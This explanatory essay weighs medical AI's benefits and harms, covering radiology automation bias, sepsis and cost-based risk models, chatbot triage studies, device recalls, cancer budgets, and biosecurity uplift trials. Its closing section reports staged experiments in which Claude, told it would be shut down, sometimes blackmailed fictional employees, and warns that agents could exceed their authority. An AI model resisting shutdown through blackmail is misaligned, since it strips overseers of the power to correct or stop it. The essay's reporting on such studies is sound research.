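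The experiment shows that the bias exists, but not how often it harms patients. The radiologists were not treating anyone, and they always saw a suggestion, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same images without one. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using real software found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so any over-reliance there did not cancel out the benefit.

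AI can also make a doctor more certain without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists who saw the AI's output sometimes kept their grade for a breast image but changed how confident they were in it, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A trainee who becomes more confident in a wrong reading is less likely to ask a colleague.

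Dratsch proposes showing how probable each AI result is, teaching users how the system reasons and holding them accountable for their decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023). Hospitals could also have the radiologist read the image first and run the AI afterwards, as in one arm of Britain's EDITH trial. Simply training doctors to distrust AI would create the opposite problem, in which they reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

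### Tools that fail in a new hospital

AI software trained on records from particular hospitals can be less accurate where the patients, equipment or record-keeping differ. The standard example is a model for predicting sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test of it.

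Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, using the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's accuracy was 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

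Part of the problem was timing. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported that the model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a serious infection. The model was therefore relying heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and by then a warning was least useful.

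Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures don't describe the current version. A hospital can test any new tool by running it silently on its own patients, comparing the predictions with what happened, and adjusting the threshold before doctors see any alerts. Researchers who tested Google's mammography system this way in the NHS found that they had to reset its threshold.

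Hospitals also need to know how developers trained and tested a tool. A US federal rule required suppliers of electronic health record software to give hospitals this information from January 2025, but at the end of 2025 the government proposed dropping the requirement.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can be accurate everywhere and still harm patients if it predicts a poor substitute for what doctors care about. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a widely used American program that scored patients so that the sickest could get extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a substitute for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care, so the program gave them lower scores.

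At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that selecting equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not have helped. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the program's target to a combination of health and costs.

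The same mistake could occur in cancer care. Suppose a hospital trains a model on recorded cancer diagnoses to decide whom to invite for scans. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the model would rate them as low risk and the hospital would invite fewer of them. Developers can check for this error by comparing the model's scores with a measure that depends less on access to care, such as the stage of tumours at diagnosis in each group. A US rule from 2024 required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

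### Chatbots that patients use on their own

Patients increasingly ask a chatbot before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health-research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional.

The best test with real users is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

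| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly better than people using the models |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as people using the models |

Information got lost in the conversations between users and chatbots. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the exchanges and found that in 16 the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but many users left it out of their answer. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

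The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they studied. They acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would do better with them.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026 could judge how urgently patients needed care. The system recognised obvious emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if the description included a friend or relative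 playing down the symptoms.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect normal use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also argues that the test's format affects the result. The objection is fair, and the study's 960 responses came from only 60 basic cases. But conversation doesn't necessarily help, since Bean's participants could ask as many questions as they liked and still did much worse than the models alone.

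Other models have done better in narrower tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. A chatbot can also avoid missing emergencies by sending too many people to hospital. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies but got only 42% of all cases right, mostly because it overestimated how urgent they were.

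None of these newer tests used members of the public, so the main finding of the 2024 experiment has not been retested on current models. Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with real users before release, but American regulators do not necessarily require this. Whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, and Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

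### Faulty devices and what injury reports show

Some equipment that surgeons use inside the body also includes AI. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years the system was on the market before its maker added AI in 2021. It received at least 100 in about the next four years, and at least ten people were injured in that period. Two patients who had strokes are suing, claiming that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury.

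Reports per year therefore rose about ninefold, but the risk per operation may have risen much less, or not at all. The FDA doesn't know how many operations surgeons performed with the device, and a ninefold increase in use would produce the same figures. Some incidents generate several reports and others none. A report shows only that someone linked the device to an injury. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had missed only one.

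The reports are still a reason to investigate. To find out whether the AI caused the injuries, researchers would need to compare injury rates with and without it. That would require a registry of all operations, with the software version and outcome of each.

Recalls are a somewhat stronger warning sign, because a company or regulator has identified a defect. Tuoi Tre News describes a 2025 analysis that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. One likely reason is that most AI devices reach the American market without trials in patients. Their makers only have to show that the new device is similar enough to an older one, which may not have used AI. The FDA also has fewer people to check these devices, because about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main review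 unit for imaging software left during the government cuts of early 2025.

### Small error rates and large populations

Suppose a screening tool has a 1% false-positive rate and doctors use it on one million healthy people. It will wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If one in ten of those then has an invasive test, such as a biopsy, and 1% of those tests cause a serious complication, ten healthy people will be seriously harmed. The other 9,990 may still face weeks of worry and further scans. If everyone is screened each year for ten years and the errors are independent, about 96,000 people (1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%) will have at least one false alarm. These figures don't include any overdiagnosis.

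Whether 10,000 false alarms is too many depends on what the tool replaces. In MASAI, reading mammograms with or without AI wrongly flagged about 1.5% of women without cancer, or 15,000 per million. A tool that cut this to 1% and missed no more cancers would spare 5,000 women per million a false alarm. A tool with the same 1% rate for a disease that nobody currently screens for would add 10,000 false alarms per million.

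Care without AI has many errors too. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. They extrapolated from smaller studies, so the figure may be too high. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that only about 22,000 people a year die preventable deaths in American hospitals, though that figure excludes disabilities and people misdiagnosed elsewhere. Even so, there are enough errors for AI to prevent many of them. In MASAI, pairs of radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers that appeared within two years.

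AI can also reduce errors when it checks a professional's work instead of replacing it. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI system that reviewed their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI stands to benefit from the result, and the study did not show that patients recovered more often.

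On this evidence, refusing AI altogether would probably harm more patients than using it carefully, at least in breast screening. The case for AI is much weaker for tools that hospitals have not tested on their own patients, and for chatbots that patients use alone, which did not beat an internet search in the one large randomised study. AI errors can also spread more widely than most human errors, because a faulty software update can cause the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

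### What monitoring after release would detect

Hospitals can notice a rise in false alarms quickly, because the extra patients come back for tests within weeks. Missed cancers are harder to see. Suppose an update lowers the number of cancers found from 5 to 4 per 1,000 women screened. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, analysts would need data on about 70,000 women before the update and another 70,000 after it. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would take seven years to collect the second group. The NHS, which screens about 1.9 million a year, could collect it in two weeks by pooling data from all its sites, if they all received the update at once.

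Even with pooled data, hospitals can't immediately tell whether the software is missing cancers or the women attending screening have changed. The clearest evidence of missed cancers would be a rise in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and take two or three years to appear. Hospitals can find out sooner by running the old and new versions of the software on the same images and asking radiologists to examine the cases where the results differ.

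Hospitals would miss some failures unless they looked for them specifically. They can detect a loss of skill only if doctors sometimes work without the software. Analysts can detect biased scores only by comparing groups on actual health, since a model that predicts costs correctly will pass any check based on costs. Chatbot companies usually don't know the outcome, because they can see the conversation but not whether the user went to hospital.

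Current rules mainly cover injuries that someone has already noticed. If software misses a woman's tumour, the case will probably never appear in an incident report, because neither she nor her doctor will know that another reader might have found it. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but hospitals have no general duty to publish how accurate their AI tools are. The EU goes further by requiring makers of medical devices to have a plan for collecting performance data after release and to report serious incidents within 15 days at most. The EU's AI Act is due to add requirements for record-keeping and human oversight for many of these devices.

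## What happens if health policy counts on gains that do not come

Hopes for AI can harm people who never encounter a medical AI tool. If governments expect AI to cure cancer soon, they may spend less on the measures that prevent cancer deaths now. Some people would then die as a result, even if every AI system was safe and worked as intended, so better software testing can't prevent this kind of harm.

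Tuberculosis cases in the United States had fallen for decades by 1972, and many officials thought the disease was disappearing. That year, the federal government stopped earmarking grants for tuberculosis control. Cases rose by 20% between 1985 and 1992, and New York City alone spent more than $1 billion to regain control. The lost funding was only part of the cause, since HIV and homelessness also contributed. Tuberculosis was already curable in 1972, whereas a government that cut cancer programmes today would be relying on cures that nobody has found yet.

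### Keeping or cutting the budget

Suppose a government must decide in 2027 whether to keep its budget for cancer prevention and ordinary research, or to cut it because it expects AI cures and spend the money elsewhere. The following numbers are illustrative.

If AI cures never arrive, the budget prevents 100,000 cancer deaths in the first ten years and 900,000 in the next ten, because prevention and research take a long time to work. If cures arrive at the end of 2036, they prevent 90% of cancer deaths after that date. The budget then prevents only 90,000 additional deaths in the second decade, for a total of 190,000 over the twenty years. Spending the money on something else, such as safer roads, would prevent 250,000 deaths in either case.

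| Deaths prevented by the money, 2027–2046 | Cures arrive by the end of 2036 | Cures do not arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the cancer budget | 190,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cut it and spend the money elsewhere | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Effect of cutting | 60,000 more | 750,000 fewer |

If p is the probability that the cures arrive on time, cutting prevents more deaths on average only when

60,000 × p > 750,000 × (1 − p)

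so p has to be above 750,000 / 810,000, or about 93%. The losses are unequal because a government that keeps the budget and then gets the cures has only spent some money less well than it could have. A government that cuts the budget and doesn't get the cures has lost most of the benefit of 20 years of prevention and research.

The threshold depends heavily on what else the money could do. If it could prevent 600,000 deaths elsewhere, cutting the budget would be better at any probability of the cures arriving above 49%. If it could prevent fewer than 190,000, keeping the budget would be better even if the cures were certain, because too many people would die waiting for them.

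The cures also have to arrive on time. If they came at the end of 2041, and the deaths in the second decade were spread evenly, the cancer budget would prevent 595,000 deaths. Cutting it would therefore result in 345,000 more deaths, even though the optimists were wrong only about the date.

A government can keep its budget for research and prevention now and cut it later, when large trials show that a cure works. Reversing a cut is harder, since researchers will have found other jobs and some teenagers will have started smoking.

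### Measures that already work

The case for keeping the budget depends on how much the measures it pays for can achieve. IARC's *Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors* (2026) estimates that 7.1 million of the 18.7 million new cancers in 2022, or 38%, resulted from 30 risk factors that people or governments can change. These include tobacco, alcohol, excess weight, air pollution, nine kinds of infection and 13 workplace hazards. The share was 45% among men and 30% among women, though the women's figure is probably too low because the study left out several hormonal and reproductive factors.

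No policy could prevent all of those cancers, and even a successful one would take decades, because most of them develop long after the exposure. The estimate also treats the risks as largely independent, although heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke. Estimates for deaths vary more widely. Sung and her co-authors cite a third, while *The global cancer crisis*, a review of prevention and early detection, gives about half.

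Tobacco is still the largest target for prevention in the United States, even though only 11% of adults smoke. Doherty (2026) reports in *Latest ACS Cancer Statistics Report Outlines Notable Gains, Remaining Gaps* that smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. Farhad Islami of the American Cancer Society, quoted by Patient Care Online (2025), says that smoking and deaths from lung cancer are both five times as common among people with no more than a high-school education as among college graduates. Higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws and help with quitting all reduce smoking, and they would save lives even if AI cured every cancer, because smoking kills more Americans through heart and lung disease than through cancer.

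Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) is even more effective. HPV causes almost all cervical cancers, according to Gavi's *Four in ten cancers are preventable, says WHO*. A Swedish study published in 2020 found 88% less cervical cancer among women vaccinated before age 17. Yet only about 31% of girls worldwide received a first dose in 2024.

HPV vaccination is also one of the easiest measures to postpone for anyone who expects AI to cure cancer. A girl who is 12 in 2027 will be about 21 at the end of 2036, younger than almost all women with cervical cancer. If cures arrive by then, she would hardly have needed the vaccine. If she postpones it and they don't arrive, getting it later can't fully make up for the delay, because the vaccine works best before first exposure to the virus.

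Screening offers smaller gains, and it causes some harm. In *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, Knudsen, Trentham-Dietz and colleagues (2023) modelled a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of eligible Americans screened for each of four cancers. Among people who reached the age to start screening in 2021, this would prevent about 16,000 deaths over their lifetimes (11,070 from colorectal cancer, 1,790 from breast cancer, 1,710 from cervical cancer and 1,010 from lung cancer). If screening rose by as much in each later age group, the country would eventually have about 16,000 fewer cancer deaths a year, or 2.5% of the current total.

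Colonoscopy contributes the most to the result, but it would prevent 74% fewer deaths if doctors could use it only to find cancers and not to remove early growths. The extra screening would also cause about 300,000 false alarms from mammograms, 100,000 from lung scans and 6,000 complications from colonoscopies. All these figures assume that the newly screened people never miss an appointment, so the real benefit would be smaller. The researchers also found that adding a programme to help people quit smoking would prevent 37% more lung cancer deaths, even if only 15% of them quit.

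Many patients also don't get good treatment for cancers that doctors can already treat. Jingxuan Zhao and colleagues reported in 2022 that, for six kinds of cancer, uninsured Americans diagnosed at stage I did not live as long as privately insured patients diagnosed at stage II. Some of that gap may be due to poverty and other illnesses, but the finding suggests that detecting a tumour early helps much less if the patient can't afford care. Doherty quotes an estimate that equally good screening would remove about two-thirds of the gap in colorectal cancer deaths between Black and White Americans.

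*Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal*, a 2023 study led by Meredith Shiels of the National Cancer Institute, examined how known measures could help halve the American cancer death rate by 2047. The institute lists the main opportunities as less smoking, more colonoscopies, wider use of hormone therapy to prevent and treat breast cancer, and more testing and treatment for hepatitis B and C, which cause liver cancer. Shiels said the goal "might be achievable" if more people had access to these measures. But she was projecting from the steep decline of 2016–2019. If that pace continued, the reduction would be six percentage points short of the goal, compared with 19 points at the slower long-run pace.

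Shiels's study doesn't support choosing prevention over research. Death rates from pancreatic cancer were rising slightly, and she and her co-authors concluded that pancreatic, prostate and liver cancer all need new strategies. Neal Freedman, a co-author, said that new blockbuster drugs for common cancers or much better screening tests would help a great deal. AI might help develop either.

### What is happening to American budgets

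In January 2026 Shane Jacobson, chief executive of the American Cancer Society, warned that threats to research funding and health insurance "could reverse this progress". The research cuts have so far been smaller than he and others feared. The Trump administration proposed cutting the National Cancer Institute's 2026 budget by 37% to 40%. Congress instead raised it by $128 million to $7.352 billion, according to *Congress Demonstrates Strong Commitment to Cancer Prevention and Cures* (2026), a statement by ACS CAN, the Society's lobbying arm. That 1.8% increase is less than inflation.

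Researchers also complain that the money is slow to reach them. PhillyVoice's *U.S. cancer deaths are down, but early-onset diagnoses keep rising* (2026) describes a September report in which the American Association for Cancer Research accuses the administration of keeping funds that Congress had approved from being awarded on time. Anthony Letai, director of the National Cancer Institute, said in April that the institute had given outside researchers more money in 2025 than ever before. Fierce Biotech's *AACR* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the institute had awarded fewer grants, because it had begun to pay for several years of a grant at once.

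A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose an institute spends $100 million a year on five-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It supports 100 grants, and 20 end and 20 start each year. If it switches to paying for new grants in full up front, it still owes $80 million for old grants in the first year, so it can start only four new ones with the remaining $20 million. The number of new grants returns to 20 by the fifth year, as Letai expects, but by then the institute has started 40 fewer grants than it otherwise would have. One Voice Against Cancer (2026), a coalition of more than 50 non-profit organisations, thanked Congress for capping up-front funding. Letai expects the institute to fund about 11% of applications from now on, a smaller share than in past years.

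The 2027 budget was still unsettled in November. The president had asked for a $5.2 billion cut to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the cancer institute's parent agency, but proposed no change to the cancer institute's own budget. ACS CAN (2026) wants $7.99 billion for the cancer institute, $637 million more than in 2026. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December. AACI (2026), which represents more than 100 cancer centres, notes that the Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. In October the president moved to cancel $810 million that Congress had already approved, according to The Cancer Letter's *Trump targets HHS in $810M appropriations clawback* (2026).

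Prevention has less political protection than the search for cures. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a House committee's bill for 2027 would give NIH 0.2% more, with the cancer institute among the main beneficiaries, but would cut $1 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's programmes to prevent chronic disease are among those that would lose money. An earlier House bill, for 2026, would have raised cancer research funding but eliminated $247 million for tobacco control, ACS CAN reported. The final law kept the tobacco money, but the health department had already laid off most of the staff of the CDC's smoking office in April 2025.

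Letai told researchers that the president and Congress "just want us to cure cancer". That attitude protects his budget, but it would also make a promise of AI cures appealing to politicians who already find prevention easier to cut.

Insurance coverage may matter more than any of these budgets. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the tax and spending law of 2025 would leave 10 million more Americans uninsured by 2034, mostly because of cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

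### Whether hopes for AI have influenced public spending

The present evidence does not justify blaming AI for the American cuts. Cohen, in *White House to propose 20% cut to NIH funding, sources say*, reports that the administration ended or froze more than 1,800 grants in 2025, targeting diversity programmes in particular, and tried to limit what universities charge for overheads. Neither Cohen's article nor Fierce Biotech's mentions AI as a reason for the proposed cuts.

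Expectations about AI have led the American government to spend more in at least one case. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order on using AI to find cures for childhood cancer, and the health department doubled the yearly budget of a childhood cancer data programme from $50 million to $100 million. Javorsky thinks AI most needs good data, so the money was probably well spent. But the extra $50 million was only about 2% of the cut the same administration had proposed for the National Cancer Institute.

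England's government has come closer to relying on AI. Its *10 Year Health Plan*, published in July 2025, says that the NHS will have fewer staff in 2035 than an earlier plan had projected, partly because technology, including AI, will save staff time. There is better evidence for such savings than for cures, since AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in the Swedish mammography trial. But few medical tasks have such evidence. If the savings don't arrive, the NHS will not be able to fill the gap quickly, because training a specialist takes more than ten years.

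### What AI investment displaces

Private investment in AI is far larger than these public budgets. IEEE Spectrum cites estimates that investors have already put more than a trillion dollars into AI, enough to fund the National Cancer Institute for about 136 years. The $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share sale would fund it for 11 years.

Javorsky would rather see more of this money spent on biological data and less on computing power. She may be right about what would help patients most, but the comparison exaggerates what cancer patients have lost. Most of that trillion dollars is for products unrelated to medicine, and the investors would not otherwise have spent it on anti-smoking campaigns. The loss is clearer when AI uses resources that are fixed in the short run, such as a government's research budget or the time of scientists who understand both biology and computing.

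Within drug development, too, optimistic investors have put their money mostly into the early stages. Insilico reports spending about $2.6 million to get from a target to a drug candidate ready for safety tests. Santoro puts the full cost of bringing one drug to market at about $2.6 billion, a thousand times as much, most of it for trials and for the drugs that fail in them. He thinks investors would do better to back AI that predicts which targets matter and which patients will respond.

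### The case for optimism

Even badly directed money can be useful. AI has attracted investors and engineers to biology who might otherwise have worked in advertising or finance. Santoro counts about 150 companies that were using AI to design small-molecule drugs by 2022, and another, Xaira, started in 2024 with $1 billion. Most of these companies will probably fail, as most biotechnology companies do, but a few good drugs could justify the whole effort. If public figures had made only cautious forecasts, much of that money might have gone elsewhere.

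Governments can also make the opposite mistake and fail to prepare for success. Suppose AI helped find a drug that prevented half of all lung cancer deaths. Each month of avoidable delay would then lead to more than 5,000 preventable deaths in the United States. Such delays are likely if hospitals have too few trial nurses, regulators have too few reviewers, or insurers take a year to agree on a price.

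Governments can prepare for cures without counting on them. Hiring more trial staff and recruiting patients faster would also speed up the testing of ordinary drugs, so the money would be well spent even if AI led to no cures. Congress took a similar approach to blood tests that screen for many cancers at once, such as Galleri. Its spending package for 2026 lets Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cover these tests, but only after the FDA has approved them and their makers have shown a clinical benefit.

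## Whether medical gains need the most capable AI, and what dangers it brings

Most of AI's measured medical benefits come from narrow systems, such as software that reads mammograms. The much larger gains that Amodei predicts would need general-purpose AI that can plan and run research largely by itself. Such AI could also help people make biological weapons, or could itself take harmful actions that nobody authorised. If medicine could get most of the gains without general-purpose AI, earlier cures would be a much weaker reason to build it.

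### Which gains depend on which kind of AI

| Hoped-for gain | Kind of AI | Best evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading mammograms | Narrow | 44% less reading work in a randomised trial |
| Predicting protein shapes | Narrow | More than 200 million predicted structures |
| Designing molecules | Mostly narrow | More drugs pass phase I, but no clear advantage in phase II |
| Checking clinicians' decisions | General-purpose, already available | 16% fewer diagnostic errors in Kenyan clinics |
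| Running whole research programmes | General-purpose, more capable than today's | One disputed enzyme discovery |

General-purpose systems already do some routine research work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes how laboratories use agents based on Claude to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate projects, tasks that can otherwise make a study take years. The account comes from Anthropic and one of its partners, so it is weak evidence of how much time the agents save.

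A general-purpose system can also use narrow tools, for example by running AlphaFold on a list of proteins and comparing the results with published studies. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether medicine needs systems far more capable and independent than the ones scientists already use.

### The case for doing without it

Javorsky, who thinks intelligence is not the main bottleneck in cancer medicine, argues that AI companies take credit for other people's work. In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast interview, she says the progress so far comes from scientists who build a model for one problem and train it on carefully chosen data. Her examples include software that predicts whether a new compound will be toxic, based on compounds whose effects doctors already know, and software that helps surgeons see whether they have removed a whole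 tumour. She presents UK Biobank, which has followed about 500,000 people for many years, as the example to follow in collecting the data.

The table supports Javorsky on where the measured gains have come from. But she goes too far in saying that large companies are not developing these tools, since Alphabet owns Isomorphic Labs, one of the best-funded companies in drug design. Some of her other evidence is also weak. She says medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, but the Center for Humane Technology later pointed out that the paper behind this figure gives no method for it. In her essay, she writes that drug approvals have been flat for decades, but the FDA now approves about twice as many new drugs a year as it did in the 2000s.

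She also argues that no computer could simulate even a minute of a human body's activity from the laws of physics. That may be true, but AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from examples, without simulating how each protein folds. A more general system might not need a full simulation of the body either.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads Javorsky's employer, the Future of Life Institute, makes the broader case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human. He classifies AI by its autonomy, generality and capability, and would prohibit systems that are high in all three while allowing most others as "Tool AI". This would permit some general-purpose AI as well as narrow AI. For example, an assistant of roughly human ability could still help a biologist, provided that people made the important decisions.

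Aguirre admits that cures would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". He argues that humanity can build the more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. This leaves out the people who would die of cancer or other diseases in the meantime. He argues more convincingly that new medicines would be of little use if powerful AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society.

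### Why broader reasoning might be necessary

Narrow models have helped less with choosing drug targets, because there is no large set of right answers to learn from. Researchers have to combine genetics, cell experiments, results from failed drugs and observations of patients, then devise an experiment to test the target. A system that can only predict how molecules fit together can't do this. It also can't design a trial, because the choice of patients, dose and endpoint depends on biology, statistics and what regulators will accept.

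Amodei expects his "virtual biologist" to do all of this work. He thinks slow experiments and poor data would hold it back at first, but that it would later find ways around them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments.

This is plausible, but people already do this kind of reasoning, and Javorsky argues that there are more good scientists than laboratories can support. If she is right, a million AI biologists would help only if they chose better experiments, since laboratories could not run many more. Whether they would is the central question, and it has no good answer yet. A convincing test would compare how drug targets chosen by AI and by experts perform in phase II trials, which would take most of a decade.

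If Amodei is right about the benefits, they are harder to separate from the dangers. An agent that can run a drug programme must be able to pursue a goal for weeks, order materials and find ways around obstacles. Those abilities would be just as useful to someone planning an attack, and they would make the agent harder to stop if it pursued the wrong goal.

### Biology that can heal or harm

Knowing how viruses enter human cells helps scientists design vaccines and gene therapies, but it could also help someone start an epidemic. Such knowledge is called dual-use. Narrow AI has this problem too. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company reported that software they used to avoid toxic molecules could instead propose thousands of very toxic ones. They did not make any of these molecules, and an attacker would still have needed a chemist's skills to do so. A chatbot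 adds a different risk because it can explain things to people with no training.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that highly capable AI could remove an important protection against someone releasing a plague. Most people who might want to do it lack the skill, and the few who have the skill usually have careers and a lot to lose.

Suppose one person in a million would want to cause an epidemic and 100,000 people know how. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If AI gave the skill to a billion people, that number would rise to 1,000. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on whether AI can give an untrained person the skill.

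In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to attempt five tasks that model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others could use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

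Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also gave many wrong technical details, which beginners may not have been able to recognise.

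So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). They also got further through almost every stage of the work. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for these models and users, but a moderate one is quite possible.

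This is the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with such work. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

The result is out of date because the models of late 2026 are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who succeeded did not show that they could produce a virus on their own.

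### What the developers report about biological weapons

The trial does not show what AI could do for trained scientists, who can write better questions and spot wrong answers. Anthropic is most concerned about this group in its June 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

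OpenAI has been cautious about biology since July 2025, when it released an agent version of ChatGPT with its stricter biological safeguards, despite having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Readers can easily mistake such a precaution for a finding that the danger exists.

These reports are weaker evidence than a published trial. The companies test their own products and leave out details that could help an attacker, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. The companies also have a commercial reason to play down dangers that might delay a release, though frightening claims can also make a product look powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its share filing to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that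 critics object to the company presenting itself as the solution.

Trained scientists are also the people who would use AI to develop medicines. A model that greatly speeds up a skilled virologist's work would probably do so whether the virologist was designing a vaccine or a weapon.

### Agents that exceed their authority

The other danger is that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can't stop them in time. Until 2026 most of the evidence came from staged experiments. Amodei describes one in which Claude, told it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees, and says other companies' models often did the same. Critics replied that the researchers had set up situations that encouraged bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may include similar situations that nobody has noticed.

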